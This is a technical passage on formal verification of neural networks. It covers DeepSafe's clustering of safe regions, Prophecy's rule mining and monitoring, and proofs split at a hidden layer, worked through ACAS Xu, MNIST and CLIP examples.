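Training also affects what verifiers can prove. One benchmark uses image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easier to verify. For each network, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first four rows below are for CIFAR-10 and the last two for TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

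| Network | Largest change per pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Wide | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for changes of 8/255 caused fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, even though each pixel could change four times as much. But they classified far fewer unaltered images correctly. Widening the network for 2/255 slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images but more than doubled the timeouts.

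For networks with about five inputs and 10,000 parameters, such as ACAS Xu, the best tools can now prove or disprove properties covering wide ranges of situations in seconds. For image classifiers with a few million parameters, they can often determine whether small changes to a particular image change the classification, and they can sometimes do so for the largest network in the competition, which has 138 million parameters. Each of these proofs covers only one image and small changes to it, so it gives no guarantee for the next image the camera takes.

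## Finding regions where the answer should not change: DeepSafe

Someone has to choose the region that a verifier checks. Aviation experts could describe dangerous encounters for ACAS Xu, but nobody can write down a formula for all the images that show a 3. Most researchers therefore check whether the answer stays the same under small changes to one known input. This property is called local robustness, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still describes it as the most widely studied one. DeepSafe, an early tool from the SafeDNN project, instead uses labelled data to propose larger regions where the answer should stay the same, then checks them with Reluplex.

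### Between a single point and the whole input space

A proof of local robustness covers one neighbourhood. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that robustness in many neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in another, and that images have too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover the input space in practice.

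The obvious alternative is global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same label. A network that uses more than one label cannot satisfy this, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. In the small example network, with x1 fixed at 1, the network chooses class 1 when x2 is below 3/7, or about 0.429. The inputs (1, 0.42) and (1, 0.43) therefore violate global robustness for ε = 0.01, even though the network has to change its answer somewhere.

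In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for regions between these two extremes. They reasoned that if many known inputs lie close together and all share a label, the other inputs among them should have that label too.

### Clustering guided by labels

DeepSafe builds on k-means, a standard algorithm for dividing data into k groups. K-means starts with k randomly chosen centres and assigns each data point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It ignores labels, so a group can contain points from several classes.

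DeepSafe adds the labels as follows:

1. Set k to the number of labels and run k-means on all inputs with known labels.
2. Keep each cluster whose inputs all have the same label.
3. Run k-means again on each mixed cluster, with k set to the number of labels in that cluster.
4. Repeat until no mixed clusters remain.
5. Shrink each cluster's radius from the largest distance between an input and the centre to the average distance.
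6. Rank the clusters by density, which is the number of inputs divided by the average distance, and check the densest first.

Shrinking a cluster removes its outer part, where data may be sparse and inputs may start to have other labels. Ranking clusters by density has a similar purpose, since a few scattered inputs are weak evidence about the space between them.

Suppose the data for the small network include a cluster of four class 1 inputs: (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The centre is (2.5, 0). The largest distance from it is 1.5 and the average is 1, so the density is 4/1 = 4. DeepSafe would propose that the network should assign class 1 to every input within a distance of 1 from (2.5, 0).

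### The solver query and targeted robustness

For a cluster with centre c, radius r and label l, DeepSafe makes a separate query for every other label l′. It asks whether an input x exists such that

distance(x, c) ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

ACAS Xu chooses the label with the lowest score, so the comparison between the scores has to be reversed. An UNSAT result proves targeted robustness against l′, meaning that the network ranks the cluster's label above l′ throughout the region. If the solver returns UNSAT for every wrong label, the region is completely safe.

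Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the use of the weaker property with a network that recognises traffic lights. A developer might tolerate a green light classified as yellow but need a proof that the network never classifies it as red. A SAT answer for one label l′ shows only that l′ can score at least as high as l, and a third label might score higher than both.

DeepSafe tries the wrong labels in order of their scores at the centre, starting with the strongest competitor. That label is the most likely to have a counterexample, and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. DeepSafe also gives Reluplex the limits on each input within the cluster, which can fix many ReLUs as active or inactive before the search begins.

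For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues built the clusters with Euclidean (L2) distance, the straight-line distance between two points, but the query uses Manhattan (L1) distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each input. Reluplex cannot handle the squares in the Euclidean formula, but it can handle the Manhattan sum because ReLUs can express it exactly.

The preprint justifies this substitution by stating that the L1 distance is never larger than the L2 distance, when in fact it is never smaller. The conclusion is still right because every point within L1 distance r of the centre is also within L2 distance r, so the checked region and any counterexample found in it lie inside the cluster.

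However, a proof covers only the checked part. In two dimensions the L1 region is a diamond inside a circle, and the example cluster shows how the answers can differ:

| Region around (2.5, 0) | Lowest sum entering N21 | Can class 2 score as high as class 1? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance up to 1.5, the original cluster | −0.39 | Yes (SAT) |
| L2 distance up to 1, the shrunken cluster | −0.01 | Yes (SAT) |
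| L1 distance up to 1, the region checked | 0.05 | No (UNSAT) |

At (2.1, 0.91), for instance, both outputs are zero, so the classes tie. This point is inside the circle of radius 1 but outside the diamond, so DeepSafe would correctly prove the diamond safe without detecting the tie.

In two dimensions, the L1 region is a diamond that fills 64% of the L2 circle. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the L1 region has a volume of about 0.27·r⁵ and the L2 region about 5.26·r⁵, so the solver checks only about 5% of each shrunken cluster. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a proof applies only to the checked portion, but they do not say how small that portion is.

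### Results on ACAS Xu

The test used one of the 45 networks. The preprint describes it as having 300 ReLU neurons in each of eight hidden layers, but the ACAS Xu networks have 300 in total, across six hidden layers. Clustering grouped the 2,662,704 labelled inputs into 7,100 clusters, averaging about 375 inputs each, and left 146 inputs on their own. Reluplex then checked the 40 densest clusters, with a 12-hour limit for each.

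| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Safe against all four wrong advisories | 18 |
| Safe against some, timeout on the others | 9 |
| Timeout on all four | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |
| Not reported | 4 |

The success rate of 18 out of 40 does not apply to the network as a whole. These clusters are about half a percent of the total, and Gopinath and colleagues chose them because the network was most likely to be consistent there. Queries that timed out in 2017 may be solvable now, although the ACAS Xu queries that current verifiers solve quickly use boxes instead of L1 regions.

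Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) report a larger count in a later paper, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, with 177 proved regions, of which 125 were completely safe and 52 were safe against particular labels. They do not say how many regions they checked, so these figures give no success rate and cannot be added to the results for the 40 clusters.

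One of the proved regions is centred at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), in rescaled units, with an L1 radius of 0.28. Every point in it gets the advisory "clear of conflict". If the rescaling gives each input a range of length 1, one input can change by more than a quarter of its range while the other four stay fixed. But the region occupies at most 0.05% of the input space, because the sizes of the five changes cannot add up to more than 0.28.

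Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using such regions as contracts in the proof of a larger system. In their example, a car's braking controller guarantees that the car stops within three seconds of the network classifying a light as red. Each proved region adds a guarantee that the network classifies the colour correctly for images in that region. Images outside the regions have no such guarantee, so the car needs a monitor that detects them while the car is driving and triggers a safe response.

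### Which counterexamples count

A counterexample is an error only if the cluster's label is right for that input. Gopinath and colleagues therefore consulted the networks' developers about the six ACAS Xu clusters with counterexamples. The developers said a credible counterexample should have the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly.

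DeepSafe then repeated the search with these three values fixed, while the distance and angle to the intruder could still vary. One search used the values at the cluster's centre. Another used the cluster's most common combination, with a smaller radius to keep the search inside the cluster. Both searches returned UNSAT for two of the six clusters. In the other four, at least one search found a counterexample that met the developers' condition.

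The counterexamples shown in the preprint include "strong left" where the cluster's label was "strong right", and "strong right" where it was "clear of conflict". The experts confirmed that the counterexamples were valid but considered them border cases covering small ranges, too minor to cause concern. As with property φ2, people rather than the solver had to decide whether the counterexamples mattered. The experts' judgement may be reasonable, since the best advisory has to switch from left to right somewhere.

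### Results on MNIST

The method worked much less well on handwritten digits. Clustering the 60,000 MNIST training images by L1 distance gave 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 single images. Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters and found none completely safe. It found counterexamples for all nine wrong digits in eight of the clusters, and for every wrong digit except the one with the lowest score at the centre in the two densest.

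Gopinath and colleagues were not surprised, because MNIST networks are known to be easy to fool. The shape of the regions probably contributed too. The radius is an average difference between whole images, summed over 784 pixels, and the solver can put all of it on a few pixels. DeepCheck could change the answer for each of its ten digits by altering a single pixel. The clusters also average only about 13 images, which is little evidence about a region with 784 dimensions.

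### Does a dense cluster deserve one label?

DeepSafe assumes that every input within the average distance of a cluster's centre has the cluster's label. Gopinath and colleagues argue that similarity to known inputs is a reliable guide at short range, though it would be a poor classifier elsewhere. They name two ways this assumption can fail. Irrelevant features can bring together inputs that should have different labels, so that a correct answer looks like an error. And if the data are not representative, the network and the cluster may agree on a label that is wrong for part of the region, and DeepSafe would then report the region as safe.

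*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) says in the abstract of its published version that inputs in a safe region are "guaranteed to be classified correctly". The solver proves only that the network gives all these inputs the cluster's label, which is assumed to be correct.

The labels for ACAS Xu warrant some caution. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, experts supplied important values for each of the five inputs, and the group ran the network on every combination of them. They then used the network's own advisories, which they say "were verified", as the known labels. If that check missed any errors, DeepSafe could prove that the network repeats the same wrong advisory throughout a region. This is a real possibility because Boniol and colleagues found that the networks they examined often disagreed with the ACAS Xu tables in states that call for a turn.

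DeepSafe is also least useful where data are sparse, because it skips low-density clusters and a cluster with one input has a radius of zero. Gopinath and colleagues suggest using sparse clusters to decide where to collect more training data, and searching near the edges of clusters for further errors.

### Later ways of choosing regions

ACAS tables provide correct labels on a regular grid, which makes clustering by distance unnecessary. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues used this grid to test networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory and divided each group into boxes that contained no point with a different advisory. The boxes leave out the decision boundaries, where the advisory has to change, and some other areas.

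When Marabou found a counterexample in a box, the program divided the box into four and checked each part. It continued until the sides were down to 5% of each input's full range, then computed the share of the original box it had proved robust. This is more informative than a single SAT or UNSAT answer, because a large box with one tiny flaw can still score close to 100%. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes VERAPAK, a verifier that likewise keeps dividing a region until it has classified every part as safe or unsafe, or has run out of time.

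Irfan and colleagues sampled 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 networks. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the volume checked, and 41 networks exceeded 95%, but the worst reached only 67.03%. Every network had counterexamples. The median solving time was 3 seconds, and the solver finished all but 98 boxes within 20 minutes on four threads.

Another approach checks global robustness but exempts inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence as the highest score minus the second highest. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest margin above which a given kind of change never alters the label of any input. In the small network, if y1 exceeds y2 by more than 0.02, shifting each input by up to 0.01 cannot change the label from class 1. The guarantee covers the whole input space except a thin strip along the decision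 boundary.

On images, the required margin can be too high to be useful. For one MNIST network with 100 neurons, VHAGaR analyzed changes of up to 10% of the brightness range in every pixel. The required margin averaged about 81% of the largest margin the network could produce on any input, while the most confident image in the dataset averaged 73%. The guarantee therefore applies to few real images, if any. When all pixels became brighter by the same amount, up to 10% of the range, the required margin was only 22% of the largest possible margin.

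Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use a similar definition but measure confidence as a probability. They extend Marabou to compare two copies of a network and use the same method to check fairness.

All of these methods need a meaningful way to compare inputs, which some kinds of data lack. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a ball around the numerical representation of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence. It recommends rectangular regions, whose sides can differ in length. Prophecy, another SafeDNN tool, avoids input distances by using the network's neurons to define regions.

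If an expert has already written a property, it may be useful to find the regions where it holds. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, shows that finding all the safe regions exactly is #P-hard, which makes a fast general method very unlikely. Their tool, ε-ProVe, runs the network on random points in a region and splits the region if only some of them satisfy the property. If 459 random points all satisfy it, we can conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99% of the region is safe. The remaining 1% could still contain a violation, which a proof from Reluplex would rule out.

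## Inferring properties from neuron activations: Prophecy

DeepSafe groups inputs that lie close together, which worked much better for ACAS Xu, with its five input variables, than for images. Prophecy instead groups inputs that activate the same neurons. From these groups, it extracts rules of the form "this activation pattern implies this output", which serve as the specification that a trained network lacks. A solver can then check whether a rule holds for every input that fits the pattern.

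Gopinath and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. Their patterns do not have to include every neuron. In the small example network, "N11 on, N12 off" does not specify the state of either neuron in the second layer. A pattern that includes fewer neurons usually fits more inputs, so the aim is to find short patterns that still guarantee the output.

### Input properties and layer properties

An input property is a rule whose pattern includes, for each neuron it mentions, all the neurons that feed into that neuron. Because the pattern fixes whether those neurons are on or off, each of its conditions is a linear inequality on the inputs. The inputs that fit the pattern therefore always form a convex region, as they do for a complete activation pattern.

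The pattern "N11 on, N12 off" is an input property for class 1. As the first section showed, these two conditions also determine which second-layer neurons are on, and they make y1 equal to 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is positive, and y2 equal to −y1. The network therefore predicts class 1 for every input that fits the pattern.

A layer property constrains only neurons in one hidden layer. In the small network, "N21 on" implies class 1. Gopinath and colleagues write this rule as "N21 on, N22 off", but no input turns both neurons on, so the second condition is unnecessary. The N21 rule covers 3/7 of any square centred on (0, 0), while "N11 on, N12 off" covers a quarter. The N21 rule covers more because it combines two input properties, one with N12 off and another with N12 on.

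Every layer pattern is a union of such convex pieces, but the union may not be convex. For example, the pattern "N21 off, N22 off", which makes the classes tie, holds at both (−1, 0) and (2, 1). Halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), N22 is on and class 2 wins.

Input properties are easier to describe in terms of the inputs, but each property may cover very few inputs. Two images of the same digit rarely have the same activation pattern throughout the early layers. A layer property can cover both images if a later layer responds to them in the same way. The choice of layer matters because a rule about neurons very close to the output may add little information beyond the output itself.

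### Two ways to find the rules

One algorithm, called iterative relaxation, starts from a single input that gives the desired output. It takes the input's complete activation pattern and removes as much as it can, with Reluplex checking each step:

1. Check that the complete pattern implies the output. If it does not, add the output condition, which is a set of linear inequalities on this region, and stop.
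2. Remove whole layers from the pattern, starting with the last, until the pattern no longer guarantees the output.
3. Put back the layer whose removal broke the guarantee, then try removing its neurons one at a time.

Starting from (1, −1), the algorithm can remove the second layer but not the first. It then tries to remove the condition on N11, which fails because "N12 off" also fits (−1, 0), where the classes tie. Removing the condition on N12 fails too, because "N11 on" fits (4, 3), where class 2 wins. The result is "N11 on, N12 off". This pattern is minimal in that no condition can be removed, though in a larger network a different order of removals might give a shorter pattern.

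Iterative relaxation is slow because it calls the solver at every step. The other algorithm learns layer properties from data and calls the solver only at the end. It runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in a layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here about whether particular neurons are on. The answers along each path from top to bottom form a pattern of neurons that are on or off. Prophecy discards any path whose training inputs don't all produce the same output.

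Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs to the small network:

| Input | N11 | N12 | Class 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

Their tree produces the pattern "N11 on, N12 off". But a tree that splits on N12 first could stop after one split, because the network assigns class 1 to both inputs with N12 off. The resulting rule, "N12 off implies class 1", would fit the data but be false, with (−1, 0) as a counterexample.

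The solver would find such a counterexample, and Prophecy would then strengthen the pattern by adding every other neuron in the layer that has the same state for all the supporting inputs. N11 is on for both inputs, so the strengthened pattern is "N11 on, N12 off", which the solver can prove. If a strengthened pattern still fails, Prophecy requires every neuron in the layer to match its state for one supporting input. If that fails too, it discards the pattern.

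### Rules for ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues applied the decision-tree method to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs with known advisories. Learning took about 45 seconds per layer. Their reported count of 25 layer patterns is the number of combinations of five layers and five advisories. Those combinations contain 44,971 patterns in total.

The most useful pattern was in layer 5 and predicted "clear of conflict". The original pattern had a support of 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data, but the solver could not prove it. After two rounds of strengthening, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, the solver proved the strengthened version within 5 minutes. The paper gives no support figure for that version.

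The patterns for turns cover far fewer inputs. In layer 5, the largest has a support of 2,133, and the 776 patterns for "weak left" average fewer than five inputs each. A specification mined this way is therefore most complete for the advisory that requires no action.

Gopinath and colleagues also broke the layer-5 pattern down into input properties. They proved 3,600 of these, which correspond to 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 per property. Each proof took about a minute. A layer pattern can also serve as an intermediate step in a longer proof, as the next section explains.

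### Turning patterns into explanations

A list of neurons that are on or off means little to an aviation expert, so Gopinath and colleagues translate the patterns into input ranges. An input property describes a convex region, and linear programming can find a large box inside it. Each inequality needs checking only at the corner of the box where it is closest to failing. For "N11 on, N12 off", the box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −2 ≤ x2 ≤ −1 lies inside the region, because x1 − x2 is never below 1 and x1 + x2 is never above 0.

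Two of the boxes for ACAS Xu were:

| Input | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 31,900 to 37,976 | 499 |
| Angle to the intruder | 96° to 144° to the left | 18° to 180° to the right |
| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | −2.83 | −3.14 to 0 |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | 414 to 507 | 100 to 571 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 300 | 0 to 150 |
| Advisory | Clear of conflict | Strong left |

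Experts on the system validated these rules, which Gopinath and colleagues describe as new. The experts' approval shows that the advice is sensible, but not that the network gives it everywhere in the box. Some of the boxes came from patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours. The "strong left" box is probably one of them, since all 3,600 proved properties concern "clear of conflict".

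The boxes are also thin. The first allows only one relative heading and one intruder speed. Of 20 further boxes listed for proved properties, only two cover a range of values for all five inputs. The search kept each box within the range of the supporting data, which came from a grid of chosen values.

Another way to explain a rule is to find a minimal assignment. The method starts from one input that fits the pattern and frees its values one at a time, as long as the solver can prove that the pattern still holds. Suppose x1 in the small network can range only from 0 to 1. At (1, −1), fixing x2 = −1 is enough to guarantee "N11 on, N12 off", so x1 can be freed. On ACAS Xu, this method produced the rule that the network advises "clear of conflict", whatever the two speeds are, when an intruder is 48,608 feet directly behind the ownship with a relative heading of −2.83 radians. The experts confirmed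 that the rule was valid and new.

A proved minimal assignment guarantees that changing any or all of the freed inputs leaves the answer unchanged. A heatmap, which colours each pixel by its importance to one answer, gives no such guarantee, even for pixels it marks as unimportant. DeepCheck's pixel scores could produce such a map. Anchors, an earlier method, also produces "if these inputs, then this answer" rules, but it finds them by sampling the network's outputs and gives only a probability that they hold.

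### Handwritten digits and a faster network

On MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues extracted 22 input properties and 8 layer properties from a small network with ten layers of ten neurons. Half of the input properties covered 19 training images or fewer, and one for the digit 5 fixed neurons in six layers but covered only one image. Six of the layer properties used only one layer, and each covered between 3,075 and 5,333 images. The researchers also sampled new images from boxes inside these properties. Images from a layer property showed the same digit in several styles of handwriting, while those from an input property were near-copies of one image.

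Layer patterns can also make a network faster. If a pattern in an early layer implies the digit 7, the program can return 7 without computing the remaining layers. Gopinath and colleagues call this distillation, a term for replacing a large network with an approximation that needs less computation. They tried it on a more accurate MNIST network with eight hidden layers, taking patterns from a layer of 4,608 neurons.

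If the patterns are proved, the shortcut can never change the network's answer. This network was too complex to prove the patterns, so the researchers kept those that were right at least 98% of the time on 5,000 validation images. The shortcut reduced computing time by 22%, but it also lowered accuracy from 0.9943 to 0.9903, which means 97 errors per 10,000 images instead of 57.

### What the 2025 tool proves

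The original program required users to edit its code and run the solver separately. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a version with commands for extracting rules, proving them and monitoring a network in use. Its patterns can contain numerical thresholds, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", as well as whether neurons are on or off. The output in a rule can be a particular class, a correct answer, or any label the user supplies for each input. Marabou replaces Reluplex as the solver.

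The new proof procedure takes the rule with the most support for a given label and makes up to three attempts:

1. Limit every input, and every neuron in the chosen layer, to the range of values found in the supporting data. For each wrong label, ask Marabou whether it can outscore the right one.
2. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time for some labels, repeat those queries with the layer's neurons fixed to their values for one supporting input.
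3. If that is not enough, fix the network's inputs to that one input as well.

The third attempt always succeeds because it only confirms the network's already known answer for one input. A rule reported as "proved" may therefore have been proved for only that input.

Even a first-attempt success is weaker than a proof under the 2019 definition, because it covers only the region around the data, while the 2019 definition requires the rule to hold for every input that fits the pattern. For example, the supporting inputs for the false rule "N12 off implies class 1" are (0, −1) and (1, −1), so the 2025 procedure limits x1 to the range from 0 to 1 and fixes x2 at −1. The network predicts class 1 everywhere in that region, so the tool would report success. It would miss the counterexample (−1, 0), which fits the pattern but lies outside the region.

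Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an MNIST network whose two final layers have 32 and 10 neurons. Precision and recall measure how well a rule works on new images. Precision is how often the rule is right when an image fits its pattern, and recall is the share of relevant images that fit the pattern.

| Rule | Layer | Supporting images | Test precision | Test recall | Result of the first attempt |
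|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified 5 | 10 neurons | 4,332 | 100% | 78% | Proved in 15 seconds |
| Correctly classified 2 | 32 neurons | 917 | 95% | 18% | Proved against six of nine wrong digits |

The quick proof for 5 reveals little about how the network recognises a 5, because its rule uses the layer that scores the digits, with one neuron for each, and these scores decide the answer. The rule requires the neuron for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the neurons for eight of the other nine digits to stay below that value. Only 9 remains to be ruled out, so most of the proof consists of comparing numbers. The rule for 2 is a better test because it uses the hidden layer before that one. Marabou timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

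Some rules cannot be proved in their original form. One of the paper's examples is a network that estimates the noise produced by an aerofoil. Its estimate counts as correct if it is within 0.192 of the measured value, but a new input has no measured value to compare with. Gopinath and colleagues instead check that the estimate stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs in the supporting data, a condition that a wrong estimate could also satisfy.

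### Monitoring a network in use

Prophecy can also mine rules that predict whether the network's answer is correct. It trains one decision tree per layer on inputs that the network classified correctly and incorrectly. For a new input, each tree predicts "correct" or "incorrect", and Prophecy reports the majority prediction, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. The 2025 version runs the trees directly instead of searching through a list of rules, which cut the monitoring time for image networks by about 70%.

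*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared this monitor with two others, SelfChecker and DeepInfer. Gopinath and Păsăreanu co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is not independent. SelfChecker finds which class's training examples an input most resembles at each layer, and raises an alarm if the result at most of its chosen layers differs from the network's answer. DeepInfer works backwards from the output to derive conditions that the inputs should meet.

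The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. Across 29 small networks for tabular data, such as bank records, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. But the counts behind these averages are inconsistent, so they are a poor basis for ranking the three tools. For example, the first bank network made 202 errors on the test data, yet the errors listed as caught or missed add up to 648 for DeepInfer, 538 for SelfChecker and 232 for Prophecy.

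The results for a CIFAR-10 image classifier are clearer, at least for SelfChecker and Prophecy:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,251 of 1,955 | 239 | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 91 of 1,860 | 186 | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 1,511 of 2,043 | 1,423 | 0.50 |

Prophecy missed 95% of the errors at first. Pinconschi and colleagues attribute this to the trees having few errors to learn from, because the network was nearly always right on the training data. Training the trees on equal numbers of right and wrong answers raised the share of errors caught to 74%, but Prophecy then also flagged 18% of the correct answers. On an aircraft, such frequent false alarms could make a monitor useless. Preparing Prophecy took 2 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes for SelfChecker.

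Other tools also use Prophecy's rules. AntidoteRT mines patterns from clean and poisoned inputs to detect attempts to trigger a backdoor, and NNrepair uses the rules to define correct behaviour when it changes a network's weights.

### Rules about things people can see

Feature-guided analysis replaces the network's output in a rule with a feature that a person has labelled in the image. For example, a rule might be that if certain neurons exceed certain values, the runway image contains a shadow. This resembles probing, a common technique where researchers train a small classifier to find a concept in a network's activations. Probing can show that a layer contains information about shadows, but not that this information affects the output. A solver can't prove a rule about shadows because nobody has a formula that defines a shadow, so researchers measure the rule's precision and recall on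 test images.

The original experiments used TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow a runway's centre line, and YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector for cars. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate them independently. Boeing owns the TaxiNet data and does not publish it, and the original code was not public, so the researchers reimplemented the method and tested it on MNIST and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma.

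| Network's task | Average test precision | Average test recall | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (original study) | 77% | 62% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny (original study) | 74% | 32% | 18.1 |
| MNIST (replication) | 99.6% | 60% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 99.4% | 46% | 14.0 |

The near-perfect precision in the replication is encouraging, but its features were easier than TaxiNet's. The MNIST features were single digits or groups of digits, such as 1, 4 and 7 for "line", and the network had already learned to tell these digits apart, whereas nobody had trained TaxiNet to report shadows. For lymphoma, Formica and colleagues removed doubtful cases by keeping only image patches that a network for the same task had classified with a score above 95%. The replication also used far more data, with 70,000 digit images compared with 450 labelled runway images.

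Recall depended heavily on the network. On MNIST, it ranged from 60% to 82% across three architectures, and retraining one of them on different portions of the data gave values between 75% and 85%. A rule with high precision and low recall can confirm that a feature is present, but an input's failure to satisfy the rule is only weak evidence that the feature is absent.

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga et al., 2026) raises recall by joining several rules with "or". An input follows only one path through a decision tree, so it can fit at most one rule, and the combined recall is the sum of the separate recalls. On MNIST, combining the ten best rules for each feature raised average test recall from 60% to 85% and lowered precision from 99.7% to 98.8%.

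The combined rules are much harder to read. A single rule has about 20 conditions on average, and a combination of ten has nearly 200. Reaching 95% recall on the training data took an average of 780 conditions. A rule that long may still work as a monitor, but an engineer can no longer use it as an explanation.

### A trial on a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also tried the 2025 tool on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing between captions such as "car" and "truck", without special training for that task. It classified 98% of 5,173 car and truck pictures correctly. The tool looked in one of CLIP's inner layers for rules that separate all 97 errors from 400 of the correct answers.

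Extracting the rules took 81 seconds, so the model's size was not an obstacle. But the rules did not generalize to new images. The top rule for errors flagged 11 test images and caught 4 of the 49 errors, a precision of 36% and a recall of 8%. Errors made up 33% of the test images, so flagging images at random would have been almost as precise. The top rule for correct answers had a precision of 67%, the same as the share of correct answers in the test set.

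These figures give little support to Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules "show potential". The layer produces 263,168 numbers for each image, and the tool had only 348 training images. With so many neurons to choose from, a tree can easily find a few that separate the training images by coincidence. Grouping misclassified cars and misclassified trucks separately did not help, as the top rules caught 1 of 21 cars and 3 of 28 trucks. A fairer trial would need many more errors, which are hard to collect from a model that is right 98% of the time.

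## Proving a property in two halves at a hidden layer

A proved layer pattern can serve as a step in a longer proof. To prove that a set of input limits A implies a required output B, Gopinath and colleagues look for a layer pattern σ such that A implies σ and σ implies B.

Each half can be easier to prove because it involves fewer ReLUs. In an ACAS Xu network, the only ReLUs that affect whether a neuron in layer 5 is on are the 200 in the first four layers, so the first half can be proved without the layers after layer 5. The second half can be proved without the layers before layer 5, as long as B holds for every combination of layer-5 values that fits σ. If σ fixes all 50 neurons in layer 5, only the 50 ReLUs in layer 6 remain undecided. In the worst case, searching 2²⁰⁰ patterns and then another 2⁵⁰ takes far less work than searching 2³⁰⁰.

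The second half also doesn't involve A, so once a solver has proved that σ implies "clear of conflict", an engineer can reuse that result for any other input region that should get the same advisory, and has to prove only the first half for the new region.

The idea comes from program verification, where σ is called an interpolant. The logician William Craig showed in 1957 that whenever one formula implies another, the first also implies a third formula that implies the second and uses only the symbols they share. Program verifiers use such formulas to summarise a program's state partway through a run, keeping only what matters for the property. In a network, the shared symbols are the values of the neurons at the cut. A suitable condition on these values always exists if A implies B, but it may not be an on/off pattern.

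### The two halves in the small network

Let A be the box 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0, let σ be "N21 on, N22 off", and let B be "y1 exceeds y2".

- **σ implies B.** With N22 off, y1 equals N21 and y2 equals −N21. Since N21 is on, y1 is positive and y2 is negative. This holds for every input that fits σ, inside the box or not.
- **A implies σ.** As in the direct proof with Reluplex, bound propagation shows that N22 is off, and a split on N12 shows that the sum entering N21 is at least 0.06, so N21 is on.

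Splitting the proof at layer 2 therefore saves no work here, because only a weighted sum follows that layer and all the difficulty is in the first half. But the proof of the second half could be reused for a different box.

Cutting after the first layer instead fails because no on/off pattern in that layer works for the whole box. The pattern "N11 on, N12 off" implies B, but A does not imply the pattern, because N12 is on at (1, 0). This does not refute the property, since class 1 wins at (1, 0) too. A does imply "N11 on", but that pattern does not imply B, because it also fits (4, 3), where class 2 wins.

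A condition on the neurons' values does work:

0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12 ≥ 0.06.

The left side is the sum entering N21, so the split on N12 has shown that A implies this condition. The condition turns N21 on and N22 off, so it also implies B. The condition's coefficients appear, with their signs reversed, among the multipliers in the Farkas certificate for this box. Solvers can compute interpolants from such certificates, and *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) draws on this research to explain a network's answers. Prophecy learns its patterns from data, so it may miss a condition that a proof would provide.

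### Three ACAS Xu proofs

Gopinath and colleagues tried the method on three properties of one ACAS Xu network. All three require "clear of conflict". The original publication defined the input regions incorrectly, so the table uses the corrected definitions.

| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
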